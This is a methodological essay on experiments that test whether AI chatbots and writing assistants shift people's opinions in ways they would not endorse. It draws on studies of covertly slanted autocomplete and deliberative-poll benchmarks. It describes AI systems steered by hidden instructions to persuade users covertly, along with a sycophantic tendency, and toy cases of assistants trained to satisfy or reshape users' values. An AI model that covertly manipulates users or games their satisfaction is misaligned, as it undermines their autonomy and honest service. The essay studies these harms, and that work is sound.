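# Experimental Designs for Detecting AI-Induced Attitude Shifts People Would Not Endorse

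## What the experiment is meant to detect

Chatbots and AI writing assistants can change what people think about public questions. Researchers establish this by randomly assigning people to use or not use an AI that favours one side, then comparing the two groups' opinions. It is harder to find out whether people whose opinions changed would endorse the change once they knew how it came about and had thought it over. To learn that, researchers have to run this kind of experiment first and then go back to the participants with further questions.

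Suppose two women rate their support for a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the city centre, on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly support), and both answer 50. Maria then asks a chatbot about the charge and learns that the money would pay for the bus line she takes to work. Joan writes a short post about the charge with an AI writing assistant whose operator has set it to suggest sentences in favour. She accepts several of them and notices nothing odd. Both now answer 60. If asked why she changed her mind, Maria will mention the buses, and she won't mind saying where she heard about them. Joan has no such explanation. She might be annoyed to learn how the assistant was set, or she might not be, if its suggestions put into words something she already half thought. A before-and-after survey would show the same ten-point shift for both women.

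Most people would want to treat beneficial influence differently from manipulation. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, allow that a change of view may be beneficial when a model has explained the details of a complex policy, while other influence may be manipulative. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, separate permissible preference change from outright manipulation. The experiment is meant to detect unendorsed shifts, which people would give up or reject under some stated standard, such as knowing the shift's cause and having reflected on it.

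### Attitudes, beliefs and values

The ten-point rise was in an attitude, which Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, define as a person's general evaluation of something, such as a policy, a candidate, a brand or a neighbour. An attitude can rest on beliefs, feelings, memories or a person's view of her own past behaviour. It can also outlast them, and Tormala and Rucker note that people often forget much of the information behind an attitude once they have formed it. This makes it harder to tell Maria from Joan. In six months Maria may still favour the charge but have forgotten about the buses, and she would then be no more able than Joan to explain her view. A person's failure to give a reason is therefore fairly weak evidence that she never had one.

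*Attitudes* (Albarracin, Zanna and colleagues, 2021) defines a belief as a judgment of how likely it is that something has a given attribute. Maria believes that the charge would fund her bus line. At least some beliefs can be checked against outside criteria (the book's example is that water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius), but few attitudes can. Maria's belief can be checked, so if the chatbot invented the bus funding, a researcher can tell her so and see whether she goes back to 50.

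Values underlie attitudes. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, describes them as desirable goals, such as equality or security, that apply across situations and that people rank by importance and use to judge policies, actions and other people. The same attitude can serve different values. Someone might pick free speech as the country's most important goal because they are tolerant and open to ideas or, as Schwartz points out, because they belong to an intolerant fringe group and fear government control. He therefore calls it hazardous to infer values from answers to particular policy questions. If support for a congestion charge rises by ten points, we can't tell from that alone whether any value has changed.

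Suppose the AI left Maria's view of the facts alone but changed how much she cares about clean air compared with the freedom to drive where she likes. The AI would have introduced no factual error to correct. If researchers test for the change by asking her whether she approves of it, she will judge it by the priorities the AI has just given her, and by those priorities it looks like an improvement. She might have objected a week earlier, and it isn't clear whether her earlier or her current judgment should take precedence.

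*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) draws the line in about the same place. When a person's factual beliefs change, one can ask what she would want if she were better informed, but genuine value change raises normative questions that more information does not settle. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI systems, counts a change as genuine moral learning when the user reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view authentically represents her values. This is a sensible working rule, but it relies on a feeling of authenticity that a very successful manipulation would presumably also produce. Franklin and colleagues instead stress people's preferences about how their own preferences should change, which researchers can ask about before the AI has had a chance to affect the answer. The difficulty is practical, since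 *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in moral judgment that persisted for 14 days.

### The parts of a randomized experiment

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next, and its operator can steer it by placing instructions ahead of the user's words. In a chatbot, these instructions are called the system prompt, and users normally do not see them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, steered a writing assistant in the same way. Before the model generated a suggestion, their software added a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good for society, or why it is bad. They call influence through such suggestions "latent persuasion" because nobody delivers an argument to the user, and the assistant only makes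 some opinions easier to write down than others.

The researchers then randomly assign participants to a version to make the groups alike in everything except the AI. If people chose for themselves, those who chose the AI might be younger, keener on technology, or already closer to its position. People in the exposure arm use the biased or persuasive AI, while those in the comparison arm use no AI, a balanced AI, or an AI on an unrelated topic.

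The choice of comparison matters because, as Holland (1986) insisted in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. Jakesch and colleagues had their comparison arm write without any assistant, so their estimate includes the effect of having an assistant at all as well as the effect of its slant. Hewitt and colleagues had their comparison arm chat with a language model about travel. Half of their policy topics concerned chatbots, and talking to one might itself have changed what people thought about those topics.

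Suppose researchers recruit 800 people, randomly assign 400 to each arm, and ask everyone about the congestion charge before and after. Both arms start at an average of 50. Afterwards, the exposure arm averages 60 and the comparison arm averages 54. The comparison arm may have risen because the mayor gave a good speech that week, or because answering the question once made people think about traffic. Someone looking only at the exposure arm would attribute a ten-point rise to the AI. The attitude shift is the difference the exposure makes relative to the comparison arm, which here is six points.

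Researchers report such a shift in several units. The plainest is points on the scale, such as 6 points on a 100-point scale. They may instead compare the share of people on the favourable side of the scale. If that share is 56 percent in the comparison arm and 65 percent in the exposure arm, the difference is 9 percentage points. The same difference can be reported as a 16 percent increase, which sounds larger. Researchers may also divide the shift by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. With a standard deviation of 25 points, a shift of 6 points is 0.24 standard deviations. This unit allows comparisons between a study with a 5-point scale and one with a 100-point scale, but it is less clear because it also depends on the spread of answers. The same 6-point shift would be 0.4 standard deviations in a sample with a standard deviation of 15 points.

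Chance alone would produce some gap between two groups of 400, so an estimate needs a confidence interval. A 95 percent interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. In the example, the interval runs from about 2.5 to 9.5 points. It excludes zero, so by the usual convention the AI had an effect, but the data fit a small shift about as well as a fairly large one. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many participants. Recruiting them gets expensive when researchers want to estimate what fraction of the shift people would keep, because part of a six-point shift is smaller than the whole and needs a narrower interval.

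A study with five attitude questions and several subgroups will probably turn up an impressive difference somewhere by chance, even if the AI did nothing. To guard against this, researchers can preregister the study by filing their questions and planned analyses before they see any data. Hewitt and colleagues did so for their experiment with 4,088 Americans. They later compared how far apart Democrats and Republicans stood, and labelled that comparison as not preregistered.

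### Why nobody's own shift is observable

How much of the six-point shift is Joan's? There is no way to know, and a better survey would not help. Her own shift is the difference between the answer she gives after using the slanted assistant and the answer she would have given, at the same moment, had she not used it:

Joan's shift = Y(1) − Y(0)

where Y(1) is her answer with the exposure and Y(0) her answer without it. She used the assistant, so Y(0) never happened. Holland named this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference": one can see either answer for a given person, and never both.

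Joan's earlier answer of 50 can substitute for the missing one only under two assumptions that Holland spelled out. Temporal stability means that she would have kept answering 50 without the exposure. Causal transience means that giving the first answer did not affect her later one. Both assumptions are reasonable for a light switch, which is why flicking it on and off is enough to show what it does, but they are much less reasonable for opinions. Albarracin and colleagues observe that people often form a judgment on the spot, from whatever information is in front of them or on their minds. In the example, the comparison arm drifted up by four points without a slanted AI, so Joan's ten-point shift could be four points of drift and six of AI influence, all drift, or some other mixture. Researchers also can't rerun the experiment on her without the assistant, since she can't unread its suggestions.

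Random assignment gets around the problem by giving up on Joan. The average of everyone's individual shifts equals the average answer with exposure minus the average answer without it:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

No single person has to supply both terms on the right, because the exposure arm estimates the first and the comparison arm estimates the second. Since participants are assigned to the arms at random, each arm can stand in for the whole group, within sampling error. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) still calls randomization the gold standard for causal inference. But the result is an average, and Holland warned that where effects differ a lot between people, the average may be irrelevant to the person one cares about.

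An average also does not show how many people changed their minds. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the case of a website where half of all users click whether they see the old version or the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have won over every user who would not have clicked and put off every user who would have. Kallus derives the tightest possible limits on the share of people whom a change affects for the worse. The same formula works for the congestion charge, which 56 percent favour without the AI and 65 percent with it. The AI could have won over 9 percent of people and turned no one against the charge, or won over 44 percent and turned 35 percent against it, or anything in between. Recruiting more participants does not narrow these ranges. Background information about participants can, but it determines the exact shares only in special cases.

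Asking people whether an AI changed their minds is a poor way to find out, for reasons Graham and Coppock (2021) explain in *Asking About Attitude Change*. In a 2017 poll of Alabama voters, 29 percent said that allegations of sexual misconduct made them more likely to support the Senate candidate Roy Moore. Graham and Coppock interpret this answer as meaning that the voters supported him anyway, because people asked about a change in their attitude often report its level instead. People also tend to remember their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were. In 12 of 20 comparisons with randomized experiments, answers to this type of question gave the wrong direction for the effect, a count repeated in the later *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021), Public Opinion Quarterly 85(1)*.

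Researchers therefore cannot pick out the people whom the AI moved and ask only them whether they stand by the result. Many people in the exposure arm who say "yes, that is my view" would have held the view anyway. Researchers have to put the further questions to both arms and measure how the gap between them changes. If the six-point gap shrinks to three points after everyone learns what the AI was set up to do, the withdrawn share, meaning the fraction of the shift that the new information removed, is one half. Researchers cannot tell from the experiment whether every participant gave up half of her shift or half of the participants gave up all of theirs.

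### Going back to the participants

Researchers have three tools for testing whether people would endorse an attitude shift. In a debriefing, researchers tell participants what the AI was set up to do, then ask for their view again in light of that information. In a delayed follow-up, researchers repeat the attitude questions days, weeks or months after the exposure to see whether participants still hold the view when the exchange is no longer fresh. With a reflection prompt, researchers ask participants to think their attitude over, without suggesting which way to move, to see whether participants hold it after considering their reasons.

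Only the debriefing has to tell Joan that the AI was slanted. She could answer 60 in a follow-up three months later, and 60 again after an hour of careful reflection, without ever learning this.

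## Choosing a standard of endorsement

If a researcher asked Joan today whether she stands by her 60, she would probably say yes. If the researcher first told her that the operator had set the assistant to favour the charge, she might say no. If someone had asked her a week earlier, she might have said that she didn't want software nudging her opinions. Any of these answers could reasonably be the standard for endorsement, and they can conflict. Researchers need to pick a standard before they see the data, since otherwise they can usually find one that makes the AI look harmless and another that makes it look harmful.

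Tom's case is very different from Joan's. He believes that NASA staged the Apollo moon landings, and he rates his confidence at 80 out of 100. A chatbot instructed to argue against him tells him, accurately, that observatories still bounce laser light off reflectors the astronauts left behind, and it answers his objections with more true evidence. His confidence falls to 40. Researchers have run conversations much like this with real conspiracy believers. Most people would call the result an improvement, but a week earlier Tom would have called it brainwashing. Assume that the AI caused the entire change in both cases.

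### Asking people whether they approve

The easiest standard to apply is approval when asked. After the exposure, researchers ask participants whether they are content to hold their current view. Harry Frankfurt gave this idea a philosophical basis in 1971. Pomona College's course notes on his paper explain that he thought people differ from other animals in having second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. His unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by this craving, so the craving is in some sense not his own. Joan could likewise support the charge and wish that she didn't.

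Hardly anyone is in that position with a political opinion. People who think one of their opinions is mistaken have usually dropped it already, so a great many participants will answer yes to the question, including in the comparison arm. Frankfurt's account also leads to a regress. If a second-order desire shows that a first-order desire is really Joan's, something has to show that the second-order desire is hers too, and the AI might have changed both. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon notes that Frankfurt's later articles take up this question. In them, Frankfurt answers that a person has the will he wants when he identifies wholeheartedly with some of his higher-order attitudes rather than others. But a very good persuader would leave people identifying wholeheartedly with the attitudes it had changed.

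A more demanding standard is approval after learning how the influence worked. *Autonomy and Personal History* (Christman, 1991) made a person's autonomy depend on how a desire developed. Its three conditions are quoted in *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993): the person did not resist the desire's development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it; factors that inhibit self-reflection do not explain this lack of resistance; and the reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception. *Defending Historical Autonomy* (Christman, 1993) added that the account should extend to values, character traits and many other psychological states, so it can cover an attitude such as support for a congestion charge.

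Researchers can approximate this test with a debriefing. But Christman asks whether Joan would have resisted if she had watched the suggestions arrive and known what they were for, whereas a debriefing happens afterwards, when she may have found other reasons for the view. Christman conceded that hypothetical tests like his are "notoriously problematic", because incidental details of the imagined situation, such as whether Joan was irritated with her computer that morning, can change the answer.

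His other worry matters more for the questionnaire. He points out that a person can love playing the piano and hate her teacher's methods. Similarly, Joan can be angry with the operator and still think the charge is a good idea. Researchers would then record a rejection if they asked only whether she approves of how the assistant influenced her, and an endorsement if they asked only about the charge. They should ask both questions and report the answers separately. Asking about the charge again is the better test of whether she keeps the attitude, and her anger is evidence about whether the operator treated her acceptably.

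Approval after reflection requires people to reconsider their view before answering again. This should catch opinions they picked up without considering them, and it doesn't single out the AI as a suspicious source. Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, discusses the objection that such standards demand more self-knowledge than most people have, and that so much self-scrutiny would conflict with other ways people form commitments. Someone who supports the charge out of loyalty to her neighbourhood may struggle to defend it on paper and report less support, even with no AI involved. The comparison arm has to reflect in the same way so that researchers can subtract this effect. Reflection alone won't reveal the slant, so it works better after a debriefing than in place of one.

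### Asking for consent beforehand

Researchers can also ask people, before any exposure, which kinds of influence they would accept. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) suggest asking about meta-preferences in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. These are much like the preferences about preference change that Franklin and colleagues stress. In one example, Meta asks users how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month. In a persuasion experiment, researchers might ask about true evidence, a one-sided selection of true evidence, emotional stories and slanted writing suggestions.

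Participants give these answers before the AI influences them, but they are consenting to a type of influence, and the same event usually fits several types. Joan might accept "help with wording" and refuse "sentences chosen to favour one side", though the help she got fits both descriptions. The question may also make participants wary and shrink the shift that researchers want to study. Asking it some weeks earlier, in a survey on other subjects, reduces that risk.

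Carroll, Chan and colleagues treat consent as part of what separates persuasion from manipulation. They describe manipulation along four axes: whether training gave the AI system an incentive to change people, whether the system acts as if it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. In discussing covertness, they argue that influence is persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully assents, and coercion if she knows and does not assent. Manipulation therefore seems to require that she is at least partly unaware, although they find it hard to say what she has to be unaware of. Joan, for example, knew that she was using an AI system but not what its operator had told it to do.

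*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) denies that manipulation must be covert, since a person can be aware that someone is tempting her or playing on her emotions. It defines manipulation as an attempt to lead someone astray from certain ideals. Under these ideals, beliefs are true and relevant to the situation, desires follow what the person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions are appropriate and make the important things stand out. The standard is the influencer's own view of what would be ideal for the other person. A man who sincerely holds racist beliefs and stirs up racial fear is therefore not manipulating anyone, though Noggle adds that he may be doing something worse.

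If Noggle is right, a survey of participants can't detect manipulation, because manipulation depends on the intentions of whoever set up the AI. On this view, an operator who sincerely considers the suggestions true and relevant has not manipulated Joan, even if she abandons her new view when she learns about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* calls the line between influences that undermine autonomy and ordinary ones "extremely elusive". Researchers can avoid drawing that line by reporting that people gave up their new view once they knew its cause, and reserving the word "manipulation" for studies that also have evidence of the operator's intentions.

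### Checking whether people became more accurate

For factual beliefs, researchers can check whether people moved closer to the truth instead of whether they approve of the change. They ask both arms the same factual questions after the exposure, score the answers against a key, and compare the average scores.

Most attitudes can't be marked right or wrong, and true statements can mislead. Carroll and Chan's paper gives the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real, recent crashes. Noggle counts such red herrings as manipulation when the speaker knows they are irrelevant. Joan's assistant could have supplied ten true sentences in favour of the charge and none against it, and her score on a quiz about those ten facts would have gone up. A fairer quiz would include facts that support each side. If the exposure arm improved only on the facts that suit the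 operator, researchers would have found both a gain in accuracy and a bias.

### Comparing the shift with balanced deliberation

None of these measures reveals what people would think after a fair hearing of both sides. Deliberative polling, which James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, is an attempt to find out. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials on a set of proposals. The participants discuss the proposals in small groups and question competing experts, and the organisers then poll them again. Hewitt and colleagues built DeliberationBench on the opinion changes these polls produced. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt state the principle that an AI system's influence on a user should resemble the influence a deliberative poll on the same topic would have had. They acknowledge that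 this assumes opinions in the polls change mainly through good influences such as new information, reflection and discussion.

The team took 65 proposals from four American Deliberative Polls, which had 2,460 participants in total. Three of the polls, called America in One Room, covered one topic each: taxes and benefits, climate and energy, and voting rules. The fourth, the 2023 Meta Community Forum, covered chatbots. In the experiment, 4,088 participants rated proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked with one of six models from 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1), and rated the proposals again. Each participant had a 75 percent chance of discussing the policy topic and otherwise discussed travel. Nobody told the models to persuade. In the policy conversations, the only hidden instruction was not to disclose the model's name or maker.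 On average, these conversations lasted ten minutes and participants sent 6.6 messages.

For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change after the AI conversations with the average change in the original poll. Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain it in the conversations too. The association held for the America in One Room proposals (p = 0.02) and the Meta proposals (p = 0.01), where p is the probability of an association at least this strong if there were none. The researchers found no evidence of an association among people who talked about travel (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26). This travel arm had only about 85 people per topic, compared with about 255 in the policy arm, so its averages were noisier and an association would have been harder to detect. The results are still decent evidence that discussing the policies, rather than merely chatting with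 an AI, produced the association.

Unlike the polls, the AI conversations did not bring people closer together. In the polls, the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 points, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points (p = 0.02). After the AI conversations, the standard deviation rose by 0.11 points on the America in One Room proposals and 0.10 on the Meta proposals, while the party gap barely moved (+0.03, p = 0.71). The rise in standard deviation was statistically significant on its own but not relative to the travel arm (p = 0.07), so the evidence is too weak to conclude that the AI drove people apart. The paper suggests sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as a possible explanation, but its analysis does not confirm this.

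The six models influenced people similarly, and no difference between them remained significant after correction for the number of topics tested. But participants rated DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most measures. How much people liked a conversation seems to be a poor indicator of how it affected their opinions, which is another reason not to rely on approval of the AI as a measure of endorsement.

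Hewitt and colleagues warn against reading too much into the agreement with the polls, because an AI may shift opinions in the same direction as deliberation but through a different process. Kroner Dale and colleagues add that it could move people in the "right" direction with faulty or one-sided arguments, and they recommend testing separately whether it leads people to true beliefs. They don't want developers to train models towards the benchmark and don't regard a perfect correlation as the goal, but a zero or negative correlation would worry them. A divergence on a single question needs investigating before anyone blames the AI, since it might have given people better information than the poll did. The polls also have limits. Experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and results go out of date, which is why the team left out immigration. All of the data are American,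 and another random sample might have reached somewhat different opinions after deliberating.

The paper calls its benchmark procedural because people can accept it without agreeing on which way opinions ought to move. But the benchmark compares the direction in which an AI moves opinions with the direction in which deliberation moves them. If a deliberative poll had raised support for the congestion charge by seven points, an assistant slanted in favour of the charge would match the poll and one slanted against it would not, although both operators had done the same thing to their users. A negative result is informative about an AI system that is supposed to be neutral. When the AI is deliberately slanted, the comparison mostly shows whether the operator happened to pick the side that deliberation favours.

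Averages also hide who moved. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, studied two large online deliberative polls, including the 2023 Meta forum, and proposed measuring "opinion mixing", which is how far deliberation reshuffles who agrees with whom. They use Kendall's rank correlation between people's answers before and after. Leaving ties aside, it is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

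A group of five people contains ten pairs. If everyone's support rises by one point, all ten pairs keep their order and Kendall's τ is 1. If two neighbours on the scale swap places, one pair reverses and τ falls to 0.8, but the average and the spread are unchanged. An AI could therefore match a deliberative poll on average shift and polarization but differ in whether it moved everyone by the same amount or changed their order. Even if τ matched too, the comparison would not show whether participants endorsed the change, because nobody would have asked them.

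### When the values that judge have shifted too

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the circularity problem with a toy example. An AI system can show Bob conspiracy content or leave him alone. Bob initially values seeing the content at −100, but seeing it once turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further viewing at +100. If one scores each viewing by the values Bob has at the time, three viewings total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the influence counts as beneficial overall. Scored by the values he ends up with, even a single viewing counts as beneficial. The paper calls such a situation normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy for the AI is best under all the sets of values the person could come to have.

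If a researcher asks Bob after the exposure whether he endorses the change, he will say yes, but his approval is part of what the AI caused. Like Bob, Tom objected to the change before it happened and approves of it now, yet nearly everyone thinks that Bob got worse and Tom got better. That judgment comes from knowing what the content was and whether it was true. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that changing the story behind their model, without changing the mathematics, can make the same influence seem desirable.

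One reply is to judge the shift by values recorded before the exposure, when the AI could not yet have influenced them. Researchers could ask participants beforehand how much they care about clean air, cost and the freedom to drive, and later check whether the new attitude fits those priorities. But this standard leaves no room for people to learn something that changes their priorities. The 2024 paper describes Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot. If the chatbot goes by what he valued at the start, it will keep encouraging those patterns. Earlier values also don't reliably protect people from influence. Derek, a character the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, has a great ambition to be a poet. By his present values, an AI assistant ought to push him to become one, even though he would hate the life once he had it.

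Researchers can also judge a shift by the values of the comparison arm. Carroll and colleagues define influence as a departure from the way a person's values would have developed without the AI. They have to assume that this path is known, whereas a randomized experiment estimates it, at least for the group. Researchers could describe the exposure and its effect to the comparison arm and ask whether people would want to keep such a change. This accounts for whatever the news or the season did to everyone's values, but not for an AI that improves people's values beyond what would have happened anyway. For example, moon-landing sceptics who never saw Tom's evidence are badly placed to judge its effect on him. "Without the AI" can also mean several things. For a recommender system, Carroll and Chan's paper lists a random feed, a chronological feed, a competitor's feed, and no platform at all,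 and each could give people different values to judge with.

The remaining candidate is the later, informed self, meaning Joan after she has learned about the slant and thought the matter over. This standard allows people to change their views as they learn. But judging influence by the views people end up with gives it "carte blanche", in the 2024 paper's phrase, because the earlier self has no say. A debriefing reduces this problem to some extent. If Bob learned that the operator had chosen his feed to convert him, he might well be shaken, provided he still cared how he came by his beliefs. If the feed had also changed whether he cared about that, the debriefing would have no effect on him.

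No single standard is enough. The 2024 paper considers accepting an AI policy only if it is at least as good as leaving the person alone, judged by every set of values the person could come to have. In Bob's case, only leaving him alone qualifies. This rule is too strict for building useful AI systems, but it suggests a sensible way to grade evidence. If people reject a shift in their earlier answers, in the comparison arm and in the informed exposure arm, the case for calling it unendorsed is about as strong as an experiment can make it. If these three sources disagree, researchers should report the disagreement.

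For the main result, the later informed self is probably the best standard, with a check on whether values moved. Researchers can ask both arms to rate the importance of clean air, cost and the freedom to drive after the exposure. If the ratings match closely while support for the charge differs by six points, then the exposure did not shift the average values people use to judge their change in support, and circularity is only a small concern. The match has to be fairly precise, and it could hide changes that cancel out. If the ratings differ, people's answers from before the exposure deserve more weight, and researchers should preregister how much.

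### Joan and Tom under each standard

The verdicts below are guesses about how two such people would probably respond.

| Standard | Tom, argued out of a false belief | Joan, moved by slanted suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval when asked | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Approval after learning of the influence | Endorsed, if he still finds the evidence convincing | Open: depends on whether she has reasons of her own |
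| Approval after reflection | Endorsed, unless he talks himself back into the theory | Probably endorsed, since she still doesn't know about the slant |
| Consent beforehand | Depends on the wording of the question | Unendorsed, if the question mentions the slant |
| Agreement with balanced deliberation | Probably agrees | Agrees if the operator picked the side that deliberation favours |
| Gain in accuracy | Clear gain | No verdict on the attitude, perhaps a one-sided gain in knowledge |

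Asking Tom and Joan whether they approve of their shifts cannot distinguish the two cases. A debriefing is more likely to, because Tom's reasons, such as the reflectors on the moon, hold regardless of the chatbot's instructions. Joan may find that her only reason is that she typed some agreeable sentences, and return to 50. Or she may find that she had typed what she already half thought, in which case her shift counts as endorsed, even if people dislike the operator's methods.

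Prior consent gives conflicting answers in Tom's case. Before the conversation, he would have agreed to hear true evidence but refused to let a chatbot talk him out of his theory, and both descriptions fit the conversation he went on to have. A researcher who uses this standard has to fix the wording of the consent question in advance and should probably ask about methods, since people asked about the outcome may reject any change of mind.

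People can endorse a shift that leaves them with a false belief or benefits no one. If the chatbot invented the bus funding and nobody has told Maria, she will still endorse her support for the charge. Carroll and Foote's paper describes Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. Its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health instead. She ends up eating badly and in worse health, but she is content and endorses the change. A shift can also bring benefits without being endorsed. When a country registers people as organ donors unless they opt out, many more end up on the register, largely through inertia, and most of them may never have formed a view.

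After learning that researchers had told the chatbot to argue against him, Tom might decide that the chatbot was part of the cover-up and go back to 80. His shift would then be unendorsed, even though the belief he returned to is false and the evidence against it was sound. The researchers should record the reversal under endorsement and the error under accuracy, without adjusting either figure to match the other.

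## Exposing people to a biased writing assistant

Researchers need to produce an attitude shift before they can apply any standard of endorsement to it. Joan's kind of shift is difficult to produce in an experiment because the AI has to influence people without appearing to argue with them. Jakesch and colleagues developed the basic method in 2023 with 1,506 Americans, who wrote about whether social media is good for society. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) extended the method in two further experiments. *Science Advances* published these experiments in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*.

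### From the writing task to the survey

The task has to give people a reason to put an opinion into words. Jakesch and colleagues mocked up a Reddit discussion page and asked participants to reply to a post in at least five sentences. They picked a topic that people could discuss without preparation and on which few held entrenched views. Such a topic makes a shift easier to find, but the result may not carry over to a topic like abortion.

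When a participant stopped typing for three quarters of a second, the editor sent her text to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and soon showed a suggested continuation in grey. She could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for another, or keep typing. The hidden instruction at the start of her text told the model which side to take, but the suggestions still drifted towards her own view if she argued strongly for it. The researchers therefore restated the side in a second hidden instruction just before her latest sentence.

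To check the slant, human raters then judged the model's suggestions. They found that 86 percent of the complete sentences it suggested supported the intended side, compared with 62 percent of the suggestions that only finished a sentence the participant had begun. People who start their own sentences therefore see less slanted text than people who wait for the assistant.

The software also logged every keystroke, suggestion and acceptance. Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without help, wrote about 25 percent jointly with the assistant and accepted 11.5 percent entirely as suggested. About one in four participants accepted no suggestions, while one in ten had the assistant write more than three quarters of the post.

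Dropping the people who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions would undo the randomization, even though they hardly seem to have used it. Participants who already agreed with the assistant accepted more of its suggestions, so the remaining exposure arm would lean towards its side from the start, and researchers couldn't identify the matching people to drop from the comparison arm. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) faced the same problem when they asked students to write essays against their own views. Students with the strongest views are the most likely to defy such an instruction and the least likely to change their minds, so the researchers kept those who defied it in the main analysis.

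After writing, participants answer an attitude survey. If the key question comes straight after the essay, people may guess its purpose and answer to suit the researcher (a demand effect). Jakesch and colleagues placed other questions in between. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the survey in the newer experiments also contained distractor questions on unrelated topics. When Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what the study was about, only about 14 percent mentioned the assistant's possible effect on opinions.

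Measuring the attitude beforehand is also useful, but the timing is tricky. Jakesch and colleagues worried that people who had just stated an opinion would feel committed to it, so they asked participants at the end what they had thought beforehand. The assistant had shifted these recollections too, by 14 percent of a standard deviation. Williams-Ceci and colleagues solved this in their second experiment by asking weeks in advance, but some people will then lack one of the two answers. Vaidis and colleagues, who took their baseline at least a week ahead, analysed final attitudes for 3,822 students but could calculate a change for only 2,724.

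### Effects on the text and on the writer

To measure the effect on writing, Jakesch and colleagues had 500 judges label the sentences as arguing that social media is good, bad, both or neither. People without an assistant called it bad in 38 percent of their sentences and good in 28 percent. An assistant biased toward either view made people about twice as likely to argue for it. Convenience accounted for part of this effect. On a scale from −1 to 1, the assistants shifted the texts of people who finished in under 160 seconds by 0.38, and those of people who took four to six minutes by 0.20.

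The survey is better evidence of attitude change than the essays, because a person can accept a suggested sentence she doesn't believe. In the comparison arm, 35 percent said that social media is good for society, compared with 45 percent of those who had the positive assistant. On the full answer scale, the positive assistant shifted answers by 0.22 standard deviations, and the negative assistant shifted them by 0.19 in the other direction. The essays shifted by about 0.5 standard deviations, so inferring attitudes from them alone would have overestimated the effect on the writers by a factor of two or more.

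Few participants noticed the slant. Ten percent of those whose views matched the assistant's said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, as did 30 percent of those who disagreed with it. About a third of those who agreed with the assistant and a fifth of those who disagreed thought it had inspired or changed their argument.

People who don't notice the slant might learn about it later and still agree with the suggestions, so failing to notice it doesn't show that they would reject the shift. Jakesch and colleagues came close to measuring how often this happens. After the study, they explained the experiment to 1,469 participants from the study and its pilots, gave them a link to a balanced overview of the topic, and invited comments. The comments were very positive about the research, but the paper reports no second answer to the attitude question. Asking it again in every arm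 would have taken almost no extra effort and would have given an estimate of how much of the shift remained after people learned about the experiment.

### Separating co-writing from reading arguments

Joan's assistant gave her arguments as well as wording, and her view might have shifted just as far if she had read the arguments on a leaflet. The first experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested this possibility with 1,485 people, who all wrote about standardized testing in education. As Dolan describes it, one group wrote alone, and a second used an assistant whose suggestions of about 24 words favoured testing. The assistant ran on the later model GPT-3.5. A third group read a static list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without help.

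People who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a scale from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes", with 3 for "not sure". Half a point is an eighth of that range, about twice the six-point shift in the congestion-charge example. The static list had a weaker effect, so the information in the suggestions does not explain the whole shift.

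Suppose support for the congestion charge averaged 54 among people who wrote alone, 56 among people who read a list of arguments first, and 60 among people who used the assistant. Reading the arguments would account for two of the six points, and something about co-writing for the other four. Those four points could have several sources. The suggestions arrive while a person is forming her sentences, they continue her own words, and she can include them in a post under her own name. She may also see more arguments than the list contains. Other comparison arms would isolate different sources.

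| Comparison arm | What its difference from the slanted assistant includes |
|---|---|
| Writing alone | The slant, the arguments, and the effect of having any assistant |
| Balanced assistant | The slant, with the effect of having an assistant removed |
| Assistant with the opposite slant | The influence of both slants added together |
| Static list, then writing alone | Whatever co-writing adds to reading the arguments |
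| Suggestions on screen that nobody can insert | The effect of being able to insert the AI's words |

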